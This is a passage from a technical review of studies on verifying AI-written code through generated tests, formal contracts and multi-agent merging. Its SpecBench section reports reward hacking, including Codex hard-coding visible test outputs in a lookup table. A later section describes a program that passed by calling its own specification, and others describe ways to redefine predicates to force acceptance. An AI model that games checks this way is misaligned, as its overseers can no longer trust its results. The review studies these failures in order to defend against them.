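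A much larger study, *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. It had 12 combinations of models and coding tools write test suites for 619 issues, and ran the suites on 82,579 patches. The suites from GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. If half of all patches were wrong, a patch that failed these suites would be wrong at least 64% of the time, and one that passed would be correct at least 81% of the time. A pass is the stronger evidence in this case because the suites rejected correct patches more often than they accepted wrong ones. If 70% of the patches were wrong, as in the study by Guo and colleagues, a failure would be the stronger evidence, correctly identifying a wrong patch at least 81% of the time, while a pass would be right at least 65% of the time. A team that relies on generated tests therefore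 needs to know how strict its tests are and how often its producer is wrong.

The fail-first rule does not guarantee a good test. One suite in the study by Lu and colleagues tested for a bug in Caddy, a web server, that stopped it working when a setting listed several network addresses. The suite failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. But the official tests checked the order of the addresses and the suite did not, so it accepted a patch that they rejected. It also required an error when the setting was empty, and rejected a patch that the official tests accepted. The issue mentioned neither the order nor the empty setting, so even the official labels are debatable in this case. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite both reproduced the bug and matched the official verdict on every patch for only 9.2% of the issues.

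### Tests that the producer can see

A producer that can see the tests may write code that passes them without meeting the rest of the specification. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI measured this in *SpecBench* (2026). They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification also required. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

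The most extreme case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the correct outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its program then looked up each test in the table instead of compiling it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the automatic search selected the table because its visible score was higher.

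Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked alone but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test for selecting, joining and grouping records, but only 35% of the hidden tests. When a query combined these features, the grouping code could not find columns that the join had added. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, although the agent may have failed only because combining features is harder than writing them.

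The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length, though length predicted the gap only roughly. Showing the agents more tests of combined features reduced the gap for the SQL database from 35 to 9 points but increased it for the C compiler by 25 points, perhaps because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands in closely connected code.

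Human supervision and a large test suite do not remove the problem entirely. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. It passed a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, but only 83.3% of the hidden SpecBench tests. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. The suite used in its development contained only valid programs, so it could not reveal this flaw.

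A producer's own tests are also weak evidence that its code is correct, and some models rarely write any. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench issues by six models. GPT-5.2 created new test files for 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

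Many of these files did little testing in the strict sense. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and five that check one. Printing can help a model understand a program, but printing a wrong value does not make a test fail. Asking four models to write more or fewer test files changed the number of issues each solved by at most 13 out of 500. None of these differences was statistically significant, though Chen and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out a meaningful loss from writing fewer tests.

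### Test results for separate units

Guo and colleagues reviewed whole patches, so their results do not show whether dividing the code would have helped. A team could still give reviewers test results for individual units, as long as it is clear which claim each test supports. In the shop's checkout program, one test might confirm that `parse_price("12.50")` returns 1250, and another that `charge(1250)` bills 1,250 dollars. Both results are grounded and both units pass their tests, but the customer still pays a hundred times too much.

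A unit test can support a claim about that unit, but not about whether it works correctly with other units. To find the error in the checkout program, someone has to test a complete purchase of an item priced at 12.50 and compare the bill with the price.

The fail-first rule also works less well for new units than for repairs. Before anyone has written `discount`, every test of it fails because the function does not exist, so the failure does not show whether the test checks anything useful. Xu and Wu exclude similar cases from their comparison. A reviewer could instead run the test on a deliberately faulty version of the unit. Guo and colleagues mention a system at Meta that selects tests by whether they detect planted faults. For `discount`, the faulty version might ignore the percentage and return the full price. A test that checks only whether the result lies between zero and the original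 price would pass on this version, so the reviewer should discard it. A test that checks for 750 after a 25% discount on 1000 would fail, and would be worth running on the real code.

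## Benchmarks of contracts written by models

The model that writes the code will often also write the contracts a reviewer relies on. A model may have to prove that code meets a contract someone else supplied, write contracts for several units so that they fit together, or write a contract that captures what the user wanted. A verifier can't determine whether a contract matches what the user wanted, so that needs other checks.

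### Proofs against a supplied contract

Models have become good at proving code against a supplied contract. DafnyBench tests this on 782 Dafny programs. The model is given the code and its contracts, and must add the loop invariants and assertions that the verifier needs as hints. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model proposes the hints, receives Dafny's error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tool completed 92.7% of the programs, while the model alone completed 68.5% in a single attempt.

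Success rates fall when the model also has to write the program. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny and supplied a contract for each. Their tool produced verified programs for 56.4% of them, and for 28% of the 50 hardest. GPT-5.5 produced verified programs for 11.6% of the full set in one attempt.

They then converted the 127 verified programs from the easy and medium groups into Python and ran the competition's original tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none failed because of a wrong answer. The contracts generally set no limits on time or memory, so the proofs did not cover either. Dafny's conversion to Python also caused some of the slowness.

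*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) describes using the more recent models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on 37 complex algorithms, mostly from graph theory. One was the Hopcroft–Tarjan test, which determines whether a network stays connected when any two of its points are removed. Many of the proofs took a few hours to a few days. The model drafted each contract from standard definitions, but a person had to approve it before work on the proof began. People also redirected the model when it got stuck.

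### Contracts that have to fit together

In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 400 programs with two to five functions each. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain in which each one's output is the next one's input. The other 100 have branching call patterns. Xu and colleagues removed the programs' contracts, and models had to restore them. The best model produced a version that Dafny accepted for only 2% of the chains, with eight attempts at each, and most models stayed below 1%. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had succeeded on more than 58%.

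A preprint of the same paper, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), lists 13 models, all now old, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Coder. The conference version changed the best score from 7% to 2%.

The preprint also sorts 900 failures by cause. The largest group, 39%, consists of contracts that suit the function itself but not its neighbours. One model wrote a contract for `digitSum`, which adds up the digits of a number, and left out the guarantee that the result is at least zero. Suppose the program passes this result to a function that computes a square root:

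```
s = digitSum(n)      guarantees nothing about s
r = squareRoot(s)    requires s ≥ 0
```

A sum of digits is never negative, but the contract of `digitSum` allows s = −3, so the verifier rejects the program even though both functions are correct.

Adding "the result is at least 0" to the contract of `digitSum` repairs the call, but the verifier then has to prove the new guarantee from the function's code, which requires a loop invariant stating that the running total never drops below zero. If a third function requires r ≤ 20, then `squareRoot` needs a guarantee about the size of its result, and `digitSum` needs an upper limit on s. A requirement at the end of a chain can affect every contract before it.

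In another 22% of the failures, the annotations contradicted the code or each other. One model inserted the assertion that 0 ≥ 1. In 14%, the model mishandled an argument by induction, for example by writing an invariant that no longer holds after a pass through the loop. Syntax errors, timeouts and miscellaneous problems made up the rest. Several of these mistakes concern loop invariants, which the task was supposed to leave in place, so the models apparently rewrote more than the contracts.

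The gap between 58% and 2% may partly reflect a failure to combine functions, but other differences contribute to it. If a model verified 58% of single functions and its errors were independent, it would verify about 20% of three-function programs (0.58³), well above 2%. However, Xu and colleagues chose functions with complicated control flow. Their median program needs seven loop invariants, while DafnyBench programs need two annotations on average. The two benchmarks also require models to fill in different missing pieces. A fair comparison would test the same functions singly and in chains, with the same clauses removed.

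How Xu and colleagues built the benchmark also suggests that models can do better. They had Claude Sonnet 4 translate 1,200 chains from Python into Dafny, one fragment at a time, with up to ten rounds of feedback from the verifier. It produced 564 verified programs (47%). The benchmark's 300 chains came from those programs, so Claude Sonnet 4 had already written working contracts for all of them. Its task was easier in one respect, because it could adjust the code, contracts and invariants to fit each other, whereas the benchmark fixes the code.

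Pirzada and colleagues also gave models feedback when they tested CONVER, which writes contracts to support a fixed assertion about the whole program. The ranges below cover three models.

| C programs | Number | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercises, typically under 100 lines | 45 | 82–96% |
| Simple versions of reactive programs | 17 | 82–88% |
| Programs with difficult loops or recursion | 11 | 55–64% |
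| Full translations of reactive programs, about 2,000 to 4,300 lines | 24 | 46–62% |
| Routines for reading security certificates | 6 | 33–50% |

The same checking tool verified 42% of the full translations without contracts, so dividing them let it verify between one and five more of the 24 programs. Pirzada and colleagues conclude that contract quality was the main limit on these programs, since the results improved with more capable models.

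CONVER's task is easier than DafnyCOMP's because the model can see from the main assertion what the contracts must support and can leave out everything else. For complicated functions, CONVER prompts the model to write loose contracts. Its checker explores loops only up to a limit. In one of the recursive programs, it checked lists of at most eight elements, so it could miss a fault that appears only in longer lists.

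Newer models have done very well at writing contracts for moderately complex programs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote both the contracts and the proof hints, and together solved 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs within eight attempts, with an average of two. The human solutions to the two programs they failed on needed four and ten lemmas (auxiliary theorems).

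Nobody seems to have published DafnyCOMP results for models of this generation. Xu and colleagues report that the difficulty persisted when they gave models more computation, so feedback alone may not overcome it. Still, the 2% score is a poor guide to what a model from late 2026 could do with a verifier and many attempts.

### Verified programs with weak contracts

A contract for a sorting function is vacuous if it requires only that the output be in order, because a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The table shows what happens to the input [3, 1, 2] as the contract becomes stricter.

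| Postcondition | A wrong output it allows |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| It is also as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains only values from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| The output is in order and contains every value exactly as often as the input does | none |

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings of "verified": the verifier accepted the program, the proof refers to a stated specification, or the specification captures the requirement. They measured the first two by rebuilding a published pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7. The pipeline writes a program in Dafny and then converts it to Python. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the results.

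Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. For most programs, Dafny had shown little more than that they would finish and avoid certain errors. This is because the pipeline's prompt supplies a function without a postcondition, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame how people summarise such results, rather than the pipeline.

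The figure of 1.9% may leave out some meaningful contracts. Another 3.4% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that did not refer to the specification, but such a postcondition can still be meaningful, for example if it states that the result is twice the input. The figure may also include some vacuous contracts, because a postcondition can refer to a definition that is always true.

Vempaty and colleagues tested whether contracts captured the requirement by running hidden tests on programs verified by their own pipeline, which rejects any program whose contract does not refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs failed. One possible cause is a definition that is too weak. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the definition of a correct maximum requires only a result of at least zero, so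 a function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes. Faulty tests or errors in the conversion to Rust could also explain some of the failures.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the contracts themselves on a larger scale. Four methods and five models produced 13,716 Rust programs with contracts and proofs for 762 tasks. For each program that the verifier accepted, Wang and colleagues checked for preconditions that no input can meet and postconditions that every output meets, tested the contracts on concrete inputs and outputs, and compared them with reference contracts.

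Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three checks. One that failed was supposed to return the shortest list from a collection. Its contract required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so it allowed the answer [9] for the lists [1, 2] and [3]. Methods and models with higher acceptance rates did not consistently write more correct contracts, so a team that chose its tools by acceptance rate could end up with worse contracts.

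The other 57.7% were not all bad contracts. In 84.1% of those that the comparison flagged, the verifier failed to prove that the new contract was no stricter than the reference. Many of them may therefore have guaranteed more than the reference, which is the opposite of a vacuous contract. A failed proof also doesn't show that two contracts differ, because the verifier may have been unable to find a proof that exists.

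Wang and colleagues also found likely defects in 36 of the 61 reference contracts they had selected as suspicious. In one case, they added a guarantee missing from the reference, and 10 of the 11 programs that had failed the comparison then matched it, which suggests that some models had written a better contract than the benchmark's.

### Checking a contract against examples

A reviewer can check whether a contract accepts right results and rejects wrong ones without reading the code. For sorting, the contract should accept [1, 2, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 2]. Even a postcondition of "True" accepts this case, so to expose a contract that is too weak, the reviewer also needs wrong outputs, such as the empty list, and should be suspicious of any contract that accepts them.

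In Dafny, a reviewer can do a similar check by placing an assertion after a call. In the shop's checkout program, the reviewer might call `discount(1000, 25)` and assert that the result is 750. The contract guarantees only that the result lies between 0 and 1000, so the verifier can't prove the assertion, which exposes the weak contract. Similar test assertions revealed all the defective specifications in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, though a few defects required additional tests that were supposed to fail.

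Examples cover only the behaviour somebody thought to include. In the study by Wang and colleagues, checks on inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of the accepted programs. Of the programs that passed these checks, only 63.2% had contracts that the verifier could prove equivalent to the reference. The reviewer must also know the right answer for each example, which is easy for a short list but may be hard for a scientific calculation.

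Some contracts are difficult to test even on a single example, because a computer may not be able to run a logical statement. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a system for checking mathematical proofs. A specification had to accept every correct example, about 756 per problem, and show no sign of accepting any of ten wrong ones. The wrong outputs came from slightly altered versions of a correct program. A model had to prove that the specification accepted each correct example.

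The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28%, or 46 problems. When Yang and colleagues tried the procedure on specifications written and reviewed by experts, the most successful model could prove all the correct examples for only 50 of them. The low score is therefore probably due mostly to the difficulty of the proofs rather than to bad specifications.

A reviewer can avoid this problem by asking for contracts that a computer can run. Vempaty and colleagues describe an existing check, Post2Exe, that turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong outputs. Wesselink and colleagues tested their contracts by running a Python version of each algorithm on random inputs, checking the precondition before each run and the postcondition after it. Those runs can reveal a contract that a correct program violates, but they would not reveal one that is too weak, because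 a correct program meets weak contracts too.

### Checking a contract with faulty programs

Another way to test a contract is to introduce a bug into the program and see whether the verifier still accepts it. The verifier would accept the version of `discount` that ignores the percentage, which shows that the contract does not require a discount. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the function to run this test, but does need a tool that makes such changes automatically.

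A rejection is harder to interpret. The verifier may reject a damaged program because the contract forbids its behaviour, or only because the old proof hints no longer fit the new code. In the second case, the contract would look stronger than it is. Some changes don't affect what a program does, and the verifier is right to accept those.

A precise contract can also be wrong. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) call the evaluation of specifications a bottleneck and propose a score that needs no reference contract. Breen and colleagues describe one task in the benchmark as writing the strongest possible specification for a given program. If `discount` wrongly rounded every price up, its strongest specification would describe that rounding exactly. The contract would then pass a test of whether it rejects damaged versions of the code, even though the shop wanted prices rounded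 down.

### Comparing independent contracts

A reviewer can guard against such mistakes by getting a second, independent translation of the same requirement into logic and comparing the two. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tried this with eligibility rules from 96 descriptions of clinical trials. One model wrote the rules as a Dafny specification. Another model read the original text and, without access to the limits in the specification, wrote a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. Dafny then checked whether the program and the specification agreed.

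| Model that wrote the specification | Model that wrote the program | Agreement | Direct contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% |

In the remaining cases, one model included a condition that the other missed. The second row most resembles a weak reviewer checking a stronger producer, since GPT-4.1-nano is the weaker model. A reviewer who investigated every disagreement would have to look into almost half of the documents.

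Some of the disagreement came from the experiment's design. Maji told the model that wrote the specification to stick to the literal text and the other to infer limits that the text only implied. If a trial accepts "adults", the second model might require an age of at least 18 while the first leaves age out. Without an answer key, the experiment can't show which model was right or how often two models agreed on a wrong reading, so catch and over-rejection are unknown.

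Agreement between the models is weak evidence if both start from the same interpretation. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. Dafny accepted 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt, and the specifications rejected every error Maji deliberately introduced. But the models had no chance to disagree about the text. The same problem could arise in a software team if a producer summarises the user's request for everyone else.

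One program in the main experiment passed by calling the specification and returning its answer, so Dafny was comparing the specification with itself. Maji found it by searching the code for such calls. Without that program, agreement in the third row falls to 13.2%.

### Forbidding shortcuts

Dafny has commands that let a programmer assume a fact or skip a proof, and a producer can misuse them to get any program accepted. Breen and colleagues used software to reject these commands and check that all the original preconditions and postconditions remained. A reviewer can use this kind of check without understanding the proof.

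A contract's meaning can change even if its text doesn't, because it depends on definitions elsewhere. If a postcondition requires that `isSorted(output)` be true, a producer could leave that line alone and redefine `isSorted` to always return true. The contract lock used by Wesselink and colleagues also covers every definition that the contract depends on. Breen and colleagues use another language model to look for such changes where their automatic checks do not, but that model can make mistakes.

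These rules protect a contract that somebody has already judged to be good, but they don't improve a bad one. A ban on assumptions would also have required changes to the pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt, which was designed to treat its test cases as assumptions. Removing those assumptions would still have left most of its programs without a postcondition.

### Whether contracts are easier to read than code

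None of these studies measured whether a weak reviewer judges contracts more accurately than code, and no other study seems to have measured this directly. The benchmarks test how well models write contracts or prove code against them. Wesselink and colleagues had people approve contracts but did not plant faulty ones to see how many the reviewers would notice.

The answer probably depends on the program. The Hopcroft–Tarjan algorithm is intricate, but one sentence can explain what it should find out, so a reviewer gains a lot from reading the contract instead. Sorting is less clear. One of the problems that Yang and colleagues use asks for a list in which only every third element is sorted. In Python, a single line does this:

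```
l[::3] = sorted(l[::3])
```

The specification needs three conditions. The output must contain the same values as the input, the elements at every third position must be in order, and all other elements must stay where they were. This takes more than a dozen lines of Rocq, and leaving out any one condition would make the specification accept wrong results. Most programmers would probably find the Python code easier to check.

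The language of contracts is another obstacle. Breen and colleagues found about 400 million Python files on GitHub but only about 120,000 Dafny files, so a weak model has probably seen far fewer contracts than ordinary programs. Few human programmers read formal logic at work. Wang and colleagues found defects in reference contracts, which suggests that experts make mistakes too. Breen and colleagues had to correct 14 of the 250 contracts in their benchmark when they checked it.

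DafnyCOMP does not show how well a reviewer would do by reading only the contract for the whole program, because it has no fixed statement of what the whole program should do. CONVER has one, but its main assertions are too simple to reveal much about how people would cope with a realistic specification.

Researchers could directly test whether contracts are easier to judge than code by planting the same faults in programs and their contracts, such as a discount that the program never applies and the contract never requires. Some reviewers would see only the code and others only the contract, and both groups would also receive correct versions. Comparing how often each group catches faults and rejects correct versions would show for which kinds of program the contract is easier to judge. Until someone runs this experiment, a team that asks a weak reviewer to approve contracts should at least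 supply right and wrong examples to check against each one.

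## Experiments on units written separately and then combined

Correct units can combine into a faulty program for reasons other than mismatched contracts. In four studies from 2026, researchers had language models write parts of a program separately, then ran tests on the combined code. The studies show how divided code fails, but none measured whether a weak reviewer would have noticed the faults.

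### One class written by two agents

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) used 51 Python tasks that each ask for a class, a group of functions that share stored data. Either one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the whole class, or two copies each wrote every other function and a program joined their code. The table shows the average share of tests that the finished class passed as the specification became less detailed.

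| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions, with data structures and examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| The same without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that name no data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function names and parameters only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Chacón Sartori also deliberately made the pair's job harder. One agent was instructed to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, which look up values by a key. The single agent saw the constructor, the function that sets up the shared data, but the pair did not.

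In one task, two agents each wrote part of a class that stores students' grades. One agent set up the scores as a list, but the other wrote code that stores each score under a student and a course, which requires a dictionary. The combined class passed none of its 31 tests. When a single agent wrote the whole class from the full specification, it passed 30.

More detailed specifications raised the pair's score by 34 percentage points and the single agent's by 33. Chacón Sartori concludes from the pair's gain that specifications help agents coordinate, but the single agent had nobody to coordinate with. The detail made the functions easier to write without bringing the pair closer to the single agent. The gap between them was 29 to 35 points at every level of detail, and it was similar with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

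Showing every agent the constructor reduced the gap. In a further experiment on 50 tasks with the fullest specification, the pair passed 70.8% of tests with the constructor and 59.3% without it, while the single agent passed 88.4% with it. These few lines of shared code therefore helped the pair even though the specification already named the data structures.

The cause of the remaining gap of 17.6 points is unclear. Chacón Sartori attributes it to the difficulty of writing compatible code independently, and argues that the list and dictionary instructions can't be responsible because the gap persisted when both agents saw the constructor. But the agents still had those instructions in that experiment, as did every other pair, so we don't know how well two agents would do without conflicting instructions. Chacón Sartori also did not test the halves separately, so some failures may be ordinary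 bugs within one half.

How the experiment divided the work probably matters too. Under Parnas's information hiding, the choice between a list and a dictionary would belong inside a single unit. Here the choice affected every function, and the two agents wrote alternate functions. A detailed specification did not make up for this poor division, but the results don't show how agents would do with units that share less.

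### Finding a mismatch and repairing it

Chacón Sartori also built a detector that compares the two halves without running them. For example, it reports a conflict when one half treats a field as a list and the other as a dictionary. We can treat the detector as a simple reviewer that rejects every class with a reported conflict, and count a class as defective if it passed fewer than half of its tests.

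| Specification | Defective classes | Catch | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullest | 18 of 51 | 56% | 39% |
| Names and parameters only | 43 of 51 | 67% | 13% |

The detector's precision rose from 43.5% with the fullest specification to 96.7% with the barest. Much of this increase came from the larger number of defects, since rejecting all 51 classes at the barest level would have been right 84% of the time. The detector can also miss mismatches in meaning, such as when both halves use dictionaries but store the same value under different keys.

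In another experiment, a third agent had to merge two halves written from the least detailed specification into a working class. It passed the following shares of tests on 53 tasks.

| Information for the merging agent, besides the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and parameters only | 52.7% |
| The same, plus the detector's report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification, plus the detector's report | 82.3% |

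The report did not help, probably because it showed that the halves disagreed but not which one was right. With the full specification, the merging agent did as well as a single agent that wrote the class from the start (88.3%). But it could see and rewrite both halves, so it was no longer doing divided work. The experiment suggests that one capable reader who can see everything can repair a bad division, but a weak reviewer may not be able to.

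Code joined from the two halves without a merging agent passed 0% of the tests here, compared with 24.6% in the main experiment at the same level of detail. The paper does not explain the difference. In its printed example, the agents' functions take different parameters from those in the specification, so the agents may not have received the parameters correctly. Some of the problems the merging agent fixed may therefore have been unrelated to lists and dictionaries.

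### Testing each patch alone and both together

To show that a failure comes from combining two pieces of code, researchers have to test each piece as well as the whole. Xia, Wu and Park (2026) built the STALE benchmark for this purpose in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*. They illustrate the problem with a program that looks up prices in a database.

One programmer adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup, and changes the existing update function so that it discards the copy. Another programmer, starting from the old code, adds a function that updates many prices at once. Each patch works alone, and version control merges them without a conflict. But the new function does not discard the cached copies:

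```
get_price("x")             returns 100 and keeps a copy
bulk_update({"x": 80})     changes only the database
get_price("x")             returns the old copy, 100
```

STALE runs the same tests on patch A, on patch B, and on both together. If F stands for the set of tests that fail, the interference is

F(A and B) − (F(A) ∪ F(B))

which means the tests that fail on the combination but pass with each patch alone. Xia and colleagues adopted this rule after their first method raised false alarms. That method ran only A's tests on A and only B's tests on B, but both sets on the combination. If patch B broke one of A's tests by itself, the failure first appeared in the combined run and looked like interference.

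The stricter rule also excludes some real interference. A test of the cached price after a bulk update fails when only the cache patch is present, because `bulk_update` does not exist yet. The rule therefore discards this test and would not count the failure in Xia and colleagues' example. A test of a new feature usually fails when only the other patch is present, so the rule mostly detects damage to behaviour that worked before either patch.

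### Why one rate is near zero and the other is 97%

Xia and colleagues first applied the rule to 417 pairs of pull requests that Django's developers had merged. Models rewrote both changes separately, in 834 runs. Only one run showed interference, which affected a single test.

This low rate is partly due to how Xia and colleagues chose the pairs. The developers had already reviewed and merged both changes, so the two tasks were likely to be compatible. The researchers also dropped pairs whose original patches conflicted in version control, which removed about 36% of the candidates in one batch. The rule may have hidden some of the remaining interference, since each pull request came with tests for new behaviour.

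They then built tasks in which a clash was almost certain. They took 12 helper functions from Django and asked GPT-5.5 to write new functions that call them. Meanwhile, a script changed each helper by renaming it, adding a required argument, or wrapping its result in an object. One helper, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5 wrote a function that removes spaces and hyphens and then calls `phone2numeric`. The script had renamed the helper to `phone_to_numeric`, so the combined program stopped with an error.

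This kind of failure occurred in 105 of 108 runs (97%). These runs appear to follow a looser rule, under which interference means the new function passes its tests alone but fails them after the merge. Under the stricter rule, the phone-number failure would not count either, because a test of the new function also fails when only the renamed helper is present.

Both rates can be right because they measure different things. The 97% is the chance of failure when one change breaks something that the other is certain to use. The rate of 1 in 834 comes from changes that developers had already made compatible, and it was counted under a rule that misses some failures. Estimating how often failures happen in practice would require knowing how often parallel changes break something that another change needs. At the 97% rate, about 1.9% of pairs would fail if this happened in 2% of them, and about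 0.1% would fail if it happened in 0.1%. Xia and colleagues say that measuring this would require records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

A message that described the helper's change fixed the problem in 89 of the 108 runs (82%). Some of the other runs failed because GPT-5.5 edited the helper itself and caused a merge conflict. A program wrote the messages from the finished changes, so they were complete and accurate. It could also describe other changes to names or arguments, but would have more trouble with the new rule in the cache example, that every price update must discard the cached copy. For such changes, a reviewer might have to rely on the producer's own summary, which may leave the rule out.

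### Conflicts that version control can reveal

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave agents two separate requests for the same project. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code in ways that clash when combined, though a careful solution can satisfy both. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code must work together through a shared interface. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

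| Who did the work | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |

The messages helped much less than those in STALE, which described a finished change. Here the agents wrote their own messages while they worked. Recipients left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

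In another version of the contradictory tasks, each agent could run the official tests for its own request. Each half passed its own tests on 98% of the tasks, but the combined code passed both sets on only 38%. A reviewer with correct test results for both halves would therefore have been wrong to infer that the combined code worked in more than half of the tasks. A single agent with both requests and all the tests succeeded on 98%, so the tasks were not too hard.

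One contradictory task involved the function that checks whether a name is valid in Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The first request was to reject reserved words and unusual characters in every version of Python. The second was to add an option that accepts names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. One agent rewrote the function without the option, and the other added the option to the old version. Each agent's code passed its own tests, but both agents had edited the same lines, so version control reported a conflict.

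Mediratta and colleagues examined the failures from all the experiments in which two agents worked at once. In 58% of the contradictory failures, each half passed its own tests, but no way of combining them passed both sets. Version control reported a conflict in 98% of these cases, so the problem was usually visible before anyone ran a joint test. A reviewer can notice such a warning without understanding the code, but the warning does not prove that the two changes are incompatible, because the merged code might work once someone resolves the conflict.

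In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the two halves merged without a conflict but used inconsistent names, signatures or data formats. For example, one function might return a list when its caller requires a dictionary. A merge without conflicts is therefore weak evidence that units fit together.

These percentages depend heavily on how Mediratta and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a contradictory task only if simply combining two correct solutions failed, and they warn that their results do not predict how often such tasks arise.

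### Sub-agents that share a workspace

The proposed remedy usually starts with someone dividing a single request. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, where a main agent can split a task among sub-agents and then combine their work. They ran 354 tasks both with and without sub-agents.

Dividing the work did not reliably improve the result. Claude Code solved 59% of a set of ordinary SWE-bench issues with sub-agents and 83% without. On LoopsBench, which requires much larger programs, it solved six of 28 tasks with sub-agents and two without. Dividing the work may help more on larger tasks, but 28 tasks is a small sample.

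Li and colleagues read the logs of all 1,062 runs with sub-agents and identified 804 coordination problems.

| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Shared files, shared state and merging | 33.2% |
| Managing sub-agents after they start | 29.0% |
| Dividing and assigning the work | 28.5% |
| Passing on requirements and other information | 9.3% |

Only five problems (0.6%) involved a missing agreement about an interface, but this doesn't show that interfaces rarely cause defects. The total includes problems such as waiting too long for a sub-agent, and some runs with coordination problems still produced correct programs. Li and colleagues also counted only the problems they recognised in the logs.

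One of the five occurred when Kimi Code rebuilt python-fsutil, a library for handling files. The main agent assigned files to its sub-agents without fully describing the functions they shared. One sub-agent wrote a function that returns file permissions as an integer, and another wrote tests that expect text, such as "755". The first joint test run produced nine failures, some because the tests also assumed different function signatures. The main agent had to reconcile the two versions. Neither file was clearly wrong by itself, because nobody had decided what the function should return.

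Sub-agents create a different problem for a reviewer when they overwrite files. In 120 instances, one agent overwrote finished work. In seven, an agent merged more changes after the final check, so the check no longer covered the submitted code. A reviewer can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of each approved file and comparing it with the fingerprint of the same file in the final program. A computer can do this without anyone understanding the code.

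A part can also be missing. In another Kimi Code run, five sub-agents worked on parts of a package, but the main agent never assigned the core module. The package passed none of its tests. A reviewer who checked only the existing units could have approved each one, so reviewers also need a list of the units the program requires.

### Which checks expose which dependencies

Most of these failures involve one of four kinds of dependency between units. The last column of the table is a judgement based on what each check requires, since no study tested it with weak reviewers.

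| Dependency | Example | Useful checks | Could a weak reviewer use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched signatures | A function calls `phone2numeric` after someone renamed it | Static analysis, type checks, joint tests | Yes, mostly automatically |
| Changed meaning behind the same signature | `get_price` returns an old copy after a bulk update | Contracts, joint tests, a reader of both units | Yes, once someone has identified the rule to check |
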